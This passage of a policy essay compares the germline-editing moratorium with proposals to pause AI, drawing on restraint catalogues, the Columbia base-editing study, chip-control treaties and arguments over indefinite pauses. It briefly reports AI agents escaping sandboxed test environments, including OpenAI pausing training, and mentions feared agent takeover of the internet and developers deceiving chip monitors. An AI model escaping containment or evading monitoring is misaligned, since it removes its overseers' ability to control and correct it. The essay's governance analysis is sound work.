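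A year later, on 1 June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team used a newer tool, the base editor, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter, whereas standard CRISPR cuts both strands. They targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because they were already well studied, and did not aim to treat a disease.

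The team compared the two tools at the same sites. They found about two dozen chromosome breaks at the target sites in 23 cell samples from embryos cut with standard CRISPR, but both targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 samples from base-edited embryos. The delivery method also made a large difference. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA got past the first few cell divisions, but 12 of the 37 that received it as a protein reached the later stages the team was looking for. The main remaining defect was mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells do not all carry the same edit. The team found it in seven of the nine early embryos they checked.

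Whether this work breached the 2025 call depends on which wording one uses. The May announcement is about clinical use, and nobody at Columbia planned a pregnancy. But when the organisations restated their position that November, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they defined heritable editing as "editing of embryos, gametes, or germline cells", which, read literally, covers the Columbia experiments. David Barrett, the chief executive of ASGCT, seems to have read it broadly. The blog post *Human Possibilities* (ctrlalthuman, 2026) reports that he called the work unfortunate and said it flew in the face of the moratorium.

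The narrower reading is better, because the original call was for legal prohibitions on clinical use, and the November statement urged governments to enforce bans on editing "for reproductive use". But the head of one of the sponsoring organisations apparently thought the team had defied the call, so the call did not make clear what people should stop doing.

The work does not appear to have broken the federal restrictions either. For three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions, but the team's money came from a Czech institute, a Korean fund, an American foundation and a genetic testing company. The US Food and Drug Administration is barred from considering applications for clinical trials with heritably modified embryos, as ASGCT explains, but this was not a clinical trial. In Scientific American's *Report of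 gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Egli said that the donors had consented and that two kinds of ethics committee had reviewed the work.

The biologist Alexis Komor told the magazine that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. If so, the agreement was already weak. Chinese researchers had used base editors on embryos since 2017, at least once with a collaborator in the United States. Egli's own group had edited embryos with standard CRISPR in a 2020 experiment, which Zimmer (2026) described in the New York Times.

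The team faced criticism but, as far as is publicly known, no penalty. The stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler renewed his call for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing, but wrote in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Center for Genetics and Society) that he did not support a ban on laboratory work like Egli's. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the ten-year call. Other laboratory work continued. On 25 June, the University of Cambridge announced in *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* (2026) that scientists had used base editing to study what a gene does in human embryos.

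Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for couples using IVF, is backing the next stage of the research at Columbia. It has advertised on the New York subway with the slogan "have your best baby". The researchers plan to look for ways to prevent mosaic embryos. The calls of 2015 and 2019 allowed this kind of research, and if it succeeds, it will remove one of the main reasons for the ban on clinical use. In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, the bioethicists Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross argue that such work also makes the technology look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports.

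### Guttinger's doubt about the way out

The philosopher Stephan Guttinger argued in 2017, in *Trust in Science*, that research under the germline ban could never settle whether lifting it would be safe. He thinks the Asilomar ban succeeded because scientists first contained the modified organisms, which separated research from use. They could then study the dangers safely and relax the rules as they learned more. He compares this with the ban on using electronic devices during take-off and landing. Aircraft manufacturers could test for interference on the ground, with no passengers on board, and the ban was later relaxed.

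The germline ban can contain edited embryos by forbidding anyone to implant them, because they cannot otherwise survive outside the laboratory. Scientists can still study whether the tool edits the right place, because such mistakes happen within the first days. Many countries and laboratories already follow a rule allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days.

But scientists also need to know what a correct edit does to a person. A gene may have several functions, and some effects might appear only in adulthood. To find out, somebody would have to implant the embryo and follow the child through life, which the ban forbids. Guttinger accepts that animal studies would help, but points out that new medicines still need trials in humans. He also considers extending the 14-day limit, but this would reveal only a little more of a long development. He concludes that the ban cannot deliver the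 promised safe path, so it loses much of its value as a way to earn public trust.

The Columbia study fits Maas's analysis well because it made progress on damage to chromosomes but left the lifelong effects unknown. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American that real safety involves "the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". The three organisations want safety data from several generations of primates before anyone proceeds, but even with that data, the first edited children would still be a test of whether the procedure is safe in humans.

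One could reply that this is true of many treatments. Doctors could not have known the lifelong effects of IVF before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, and regulators often accept some remaining risk when the benefit is large enough. This means a moratorium can end without the promised safe path, though it does not make that promise more credible. For AI, Guttinger's argument raises the question of which dangers developers could study during a pause, using existing models, and which would appear only once they had built or released a more capable one.

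### What advocates of an AI pause take from the case

Maas left germline editing out of *Paths Untaken*, and the best-known comparisons with an AI pause come from others. In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do the same with AI. A footnote listed human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) as examples, but not recombinant DNA.

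The letter's four examples have little in common. Greely recalled no formal call for a moratorium on human cloning, though scientists almost universally denounced cloning and several governments regulated it. The American pause on gain-of-function research in 2014 was a government decision about funding. Eugenics was a movement and a set of policies that governments carried out for decades before abandoning them. The examples support the letter's claim that societies sometimes stop, but they offer no single method that an AI pause could copy.

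The germline example also differs from the letter's proposal to limit development. Most germline rules forbid the use of edited embryos but let laboratories keep improving the technique. The closest equivalent for AI would let companies train more capable models but forbid them to release any. That would do little about dangers that arise inside the company before release.

Grace makes a more ambitious claim in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She says genetically manipulating humans would be economically valuable and likely to make countries more competitive, yet as far as she knows, countries have barely pursued it, even without explicitly coordinating. If she is right, this weakens the common argument that no country will forgo a technology that could give it an advantage over its rivals.

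Some countries have coordinated their restrictions. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids heritable changes to the human genome and binds more than two dozen countries. Neither the United States nor China is a party to it, but both have restricted heritable editing, so Grace's point still holds for the two countries that matter most in AI.

Her claim that the technology is valuable is harder to defend, because until recently the available tool was so dangerous that a country gave up very little by declining to use it. In Egli's 2020 experiment, standard CRISPR failed to repair the target gene in about half of the embryos, and in some it destroyed the entire chromosome. Jerabek and colleagues consider such damage enough to make standard CRISPR a highly implausible choice for heritable editing.

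Most couples also have safer alternatives to editing. *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) lists embryo testing, prenatal testing and donated eggs or sperm. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov told the New York Times that screening embryos made much more sense than a new technique with so many open questions. Dawson and Ross expect editing to be medically necessary in few cases. Their example is a couple who both have the same recessive disease, such as sickle cell disease, and so cannot produce an unaffected embryo.

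Demand for enhancement could be much larger, and enhancement is what would make a country more competitive. But hundreds or thousands of genes influence many of the traits people would want to enhance, and Egli thinks editors could change perhaps three to five genes at most in one embryo. So for now no country can gain the advantage Grace has in mind, and we don't know whether countries would hold back if they could, which is the test that would matter most for AI.

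Moral aversion, by contrast, explains why countries would hold back even from something useful. The timing suggests it played a large part. The Oviedo Convention came 15 years before CRISPR, so its drafters were not reacting to that tool's defects. Opponents of heritable editing also object to eugenics and to a society divided between the enhanced and everyone else, and better technique would not answer either objection. This explanation supports Grace's view that countries can hold back without a bargain between them, but it attributes their restraint to an old and widely shared taboo. If base editing becomes safe and companies find customers for it, it will be much easier to tell how much of the restraint was due to that taboo and how much to a tool that did not work.

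## When restraint has held, and whether AI meets the conditions

Two catalogues besides Maas's help to explain why people hold back from a technology. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, keeps *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but did not. Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers a narrower group, cases in which scientists or companies limited a risky technology among themselves.

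### How AI Impacts and Loke chose their cases

AI Impacts has investigated three cases of technological restraint and has a longer list of cases it has not investigated. In all three, ethical worries or concern about harm to other people outweighed the incentive to go ahead. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, and the group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Some countries turned against nuclear power after local protests grew into national movements, and the group estimates the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For COVID-19 alone, the group estimates the losses from avoiding such trials at no less than $1 trillion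 and 100,000 lives, and perhaps ten times as much.

If these figures are roughly right, people sometimes forgo something valuable that they would have done better to pursue. That supports Maas's view that restraint is feasible, but it won't reassure anyone who expects large benefits from AI.

The 11 uninvestigated entries in the same category range from airships to fracking and include human genetic engineering, which Grace used as an example in 2022. The sorting is also open to dispute. Maas counts Excalibur, a plan for missile defence in space, among the technologies that the United States gave up because of risk and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it outside its "resisted temptations", with other missed opportunities such as the periods when AI funding fell sharply.

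Loke used a more explicit method. In 2021 he gathered 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and rated them high (5), moderate (3) or low (1) on whether private actors led the effort, whether they were addressing harm to third parties, and whether the effort concerned a technology. The first and third criteria counted double. Seven efforts seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and he studied the six on which he found enough information. The two he judged most successful were Asilomar and the campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard and others in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany.

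Loke found five factors that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- The risk was salient, usually because of some recent event.
- The government looked likely to step in if private actors did nothing.
- The field was small. In the synthetic DNA industry, four companies controlled 80 per cent of the market.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, supported the effort.
- At least a few eminent scientists supported it too.

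Loke warns that his ratings are subjective and that he had few cases, many of them from biotechnology. A limitation that matters more for AI is that he did not score whether the parties' interests conflicted. He had wanted to, but an hour of research per case was too little to judge it. His factors may therefore describe what helps when everyone broadly wants the same outcome.

Neither catalogue can show how much any condition raises the odds of restraint. AI Impacts records only refusals. Loke includes some failed attempts at restraint, such as one on nanotechnology, whose risks seemed remote. But neither would include a field with an obvious danger, few laboratories and eminent critics if nobody had proposed limits. Without a full count of such fields and of the failed attempts, there is no way to tell whether a factor found in every success is just as common among the failures. Loke also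 has five factors and only two clear successes, too few to separate the factors' effects.

### Checking the conditions against AI in late 2026

Maas named three features that seem to have helped when one actor held back alone: the technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the work; or the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he wrote for Verfassungsblog that these features "appear absent or less strong for AI". He also thought AI lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible, but did not list them.

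The scores below are rough judgements, and they do not reflect how much each condition matters.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974-75 | Germline editing | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long development, nothing to sell on the way (Maas) | Partly: no products yet, but the method worked | Yes: no open market, few medical uses | No: companies sell each new generation |
| Single owner (Maas) | No | No | No |
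| Public aversion (Maas) | No: local opposition came later | Yes: an old taboo | Partly: most Americans think it is moving too fast |
| Salient risk (Loke) | Yes: specific planned experiments | Yes: the births announced in 2018 | Yes: agents escaping test environments |
| Threat of regulation (Loke) | Yes | Yes: most countries already had rules | Partly: the US president is opposed |
| Small field (Loke) | Yes | Partly: few embryo groups, but cheap tools | Partly: few leading companies, but strong rivalry |
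| Gatekeepers (Loke) | Yes: journals and the NIH | Partly: private funders can bypass public ones | Partly: few firms make the chips |
| Eminent supporters (Loke) | Yes | Yes, though divided | Yes |

AI fits Loke's factors better than Maas's features. Loke asked when people start trying to limit a technology, while Maas asked what made it easier to give one up. The recombinant DNA moratorium held despite fitting Maas's features poorly, but it was a coordinated stop that lasted only months.

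Revenue is the clearest difference between AI and the two biological cases. AI companies already sell subscriptions to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have been racing towards share offerings that could break records, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). However, OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

Public opinion has moved closer to Maas's third condition without quite meeting it. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said too fast. But wanting AI to develop more slowly is much milder than the taboo on germline editing. About half of those polled also thought it highly important for the government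 to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### The calls for a slowdown

Three of Loke's factors were visible in the summer of 2026: a salient risk, a small field and eminent supporters. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that research. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was still no formal agreement to pause. The White House was planning to vet frontier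 models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A large field probably couldn't agree on anything that quickly.

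The companies had endorsed a plan well short of a moratorium. According to ABC News, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once, and OpenAI said it would follow. The companies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with rivals, including China. Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible of these agreements. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

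At least one company has also stopped some work on its own. OpenAI said its agents had again escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and that it was pausing training for a second time, according to a 26 September headline linked from Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The threat of regulation is harder to assess. In 1975 the scientists acted partly to keep outsiders from regulating them, whereas Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has asked for regulation. In June he proposed binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which frontier models would undergo technical testing, as aircraft do. President Trump rejected the September calls, and Republicans largely sided with him, while several leading Democrats wanted sweeping rules.

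American antitrust law may also stop the companies from governing themselves. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on 18 September. The subscribers argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the companies had also privately discussed a joint safety body. The biologists of 1974 did not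 face this legal obstacle, because they had no paying customers who could sue them.

If the plaintiffs win, companies acting without the government could only slow down individually. They would face the collective action problem that Fountain described for NPR in October. Carlsmith thinks people often make this problem sound worse than it is by treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

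He gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and if the rival does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it might be 10 per cent. When the rival is racing, you have a strong reason to race too. When the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The situation is stable if both sides race or if both wait, so each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

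The example works only if both sides believe in the danger, and Carlsmith accepts that an actor who doesn't believe in it will race regardless. Trump's stated reasons reflect both an expectation that the other side will race and disbelief in the danger. He opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. But he has also called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and reassurance about China would do little to change that view.

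### Chips as a gatekeeper

Advanced chips might give governments the kind of leverage over AI that journals and the NIH had over recombinant DNA research. A small number of factories make nearly all of these chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) calls the concentrated supply chain an asset that governments should preserve. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and three colleagues had already drafted a treaty that relies on control of chips.

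Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, fewer than developers used for some models already released in 2025. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The drafters estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

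Peter Barnett then asks what could take this option away from governments. He describes 15 developments in four groups:

- **Hardware:** smugglers and ordinary buyers could spread chips too widely to trace, more countries could learn to make them, or developers could find ways to deceive the monitors.
- **Training limits:** developers could train one model across many small sites, or find methods that need far less computing power.
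- **Dangerous models:** once somebody has trained such a model, other states cannot verify that every copy is gone. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model.
- **Politics:** societies could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against limits, and states could refuse inspections or go to war.

He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five hardest to reverse are cheaper training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, and the three developments that involve dangerous models. The political obstacles look easier to undo, since he rates three of the five political obstacles as reversible.

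Control of chips could fail quickly because training an AI to a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 16 of the same chips in about eight years. At the faster rate, that would take about two years. The draft treaty lets clusters of up to 16 such chips go unmonitored.

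He does not claim to know when a pause will stop being possible, and expects that governments may recognise that point only after passing it. So he recommends small steps now that would not commit anyone to a halt, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. The comparison with the NIH is limited, because the NIH could refuse to fund a laboratory that broke its guidelines, whereas governments would have to compel chip makers, who profit from every sale, to cooperate.

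### Would anyone give up a tenfold gain?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, object that the economic gains from AI may be too large for restraint to hold. AI that could replace most human labour might multiply economic output at least tenfold, and they find no compelling evidence that regulation could have prevented the growth from earlier technologies on that scale. The closest precedent they find for attempted control is the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to stop AI from raising growth in world output above 30 per cent a year.

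Nothing AI Impacts has investigated refutes them. Its highest estimate, $10 trillion a year for geoengineering, is less than a tenth of current world output.

But England is a poor test of restraint, because it wanted to keep the machines for itself and went on using them at home. Its failure is a warning about export controls, including those on chips, but it is little evidence of whether a country would stop using something it considered dangerous. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call the record "sparse", because few if any such technologies have existed.

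They are also arguing about what happens over decades. They accept that regulation could delay AI's economic impact, that the largest training runs would be easy to regulate for some time, and that visible failures might frighten people into acting. A pause of a few years is compatible with all of this. The expected economic gain also depends on surviving to benefit from it, so a government that took Carlsmith's numbers seriously would value it at less than tenfold. The objection is much stronger against indefinite restraint than against a short pause.

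### A pause that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett worries instead that a pause on AI could become indefinite. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he argued that some moratoria end quickly, like the one on recombinant DNA, while others become lasting bans. His examples of the latter were germline editing and above-ground nuclear tests, which the nuclear powers suspended in 1958 and banned by treaty in 1963. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

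A government could legislate such a ban openly, regulate so strictly that nobody could build anything, or keep extending a temporary measure. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Matthew Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default too, because he sees no method of proving that a new system is safe. Developers would also accumulate computing power during a pause, so lifting it could bring a sudden jump in capability, which would give governments another reason to wait.

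He thinks a ban would do more harm the longer it lasted. People would lose the wealth and medical progress that AI might bring. As training became cheaper, enforcement would require more and more surveillance, and he doubts that anything short of a global police state could sustain a ban for more than a few decades. He would accept even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

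One reader replied that states would almost certainly end a pause before accepting totalitarian rule to maintain it, and that most of the benefit comes from shorter pauses. Another argued that a moratorium could exempt systems once researchers showed they were safe, and that governments need a "stop button" before they know whether they will use it. Matthew Barnett answered that he was criticising an indefinite pause and had taken no firm position on a brief one.

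The first reply is persuasive because the two halves of the objection conflict. If AI is so profitable that only a police state could hold it back, a pause is unlikely to last for decades through inertia. The germline bans have lasted partly because few people lose money because of them, whereas an AI pause would face opposition from investors and paying customers from the first day. The nuclear example is also less clear-cut than he suggests, since the voluntary moratorium collapsed before the treaty, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

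His point about proof is harder to answer, and it resembles Guttinger's doubt about the germline ban. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until superintelligence can be built safely, which they say could take decades. Supporters of the halt should expect the long pause that Matthew Barnett describes. Amodei's speed limit carries less of this risk because development would continue, but it would also give safety researchers less time.
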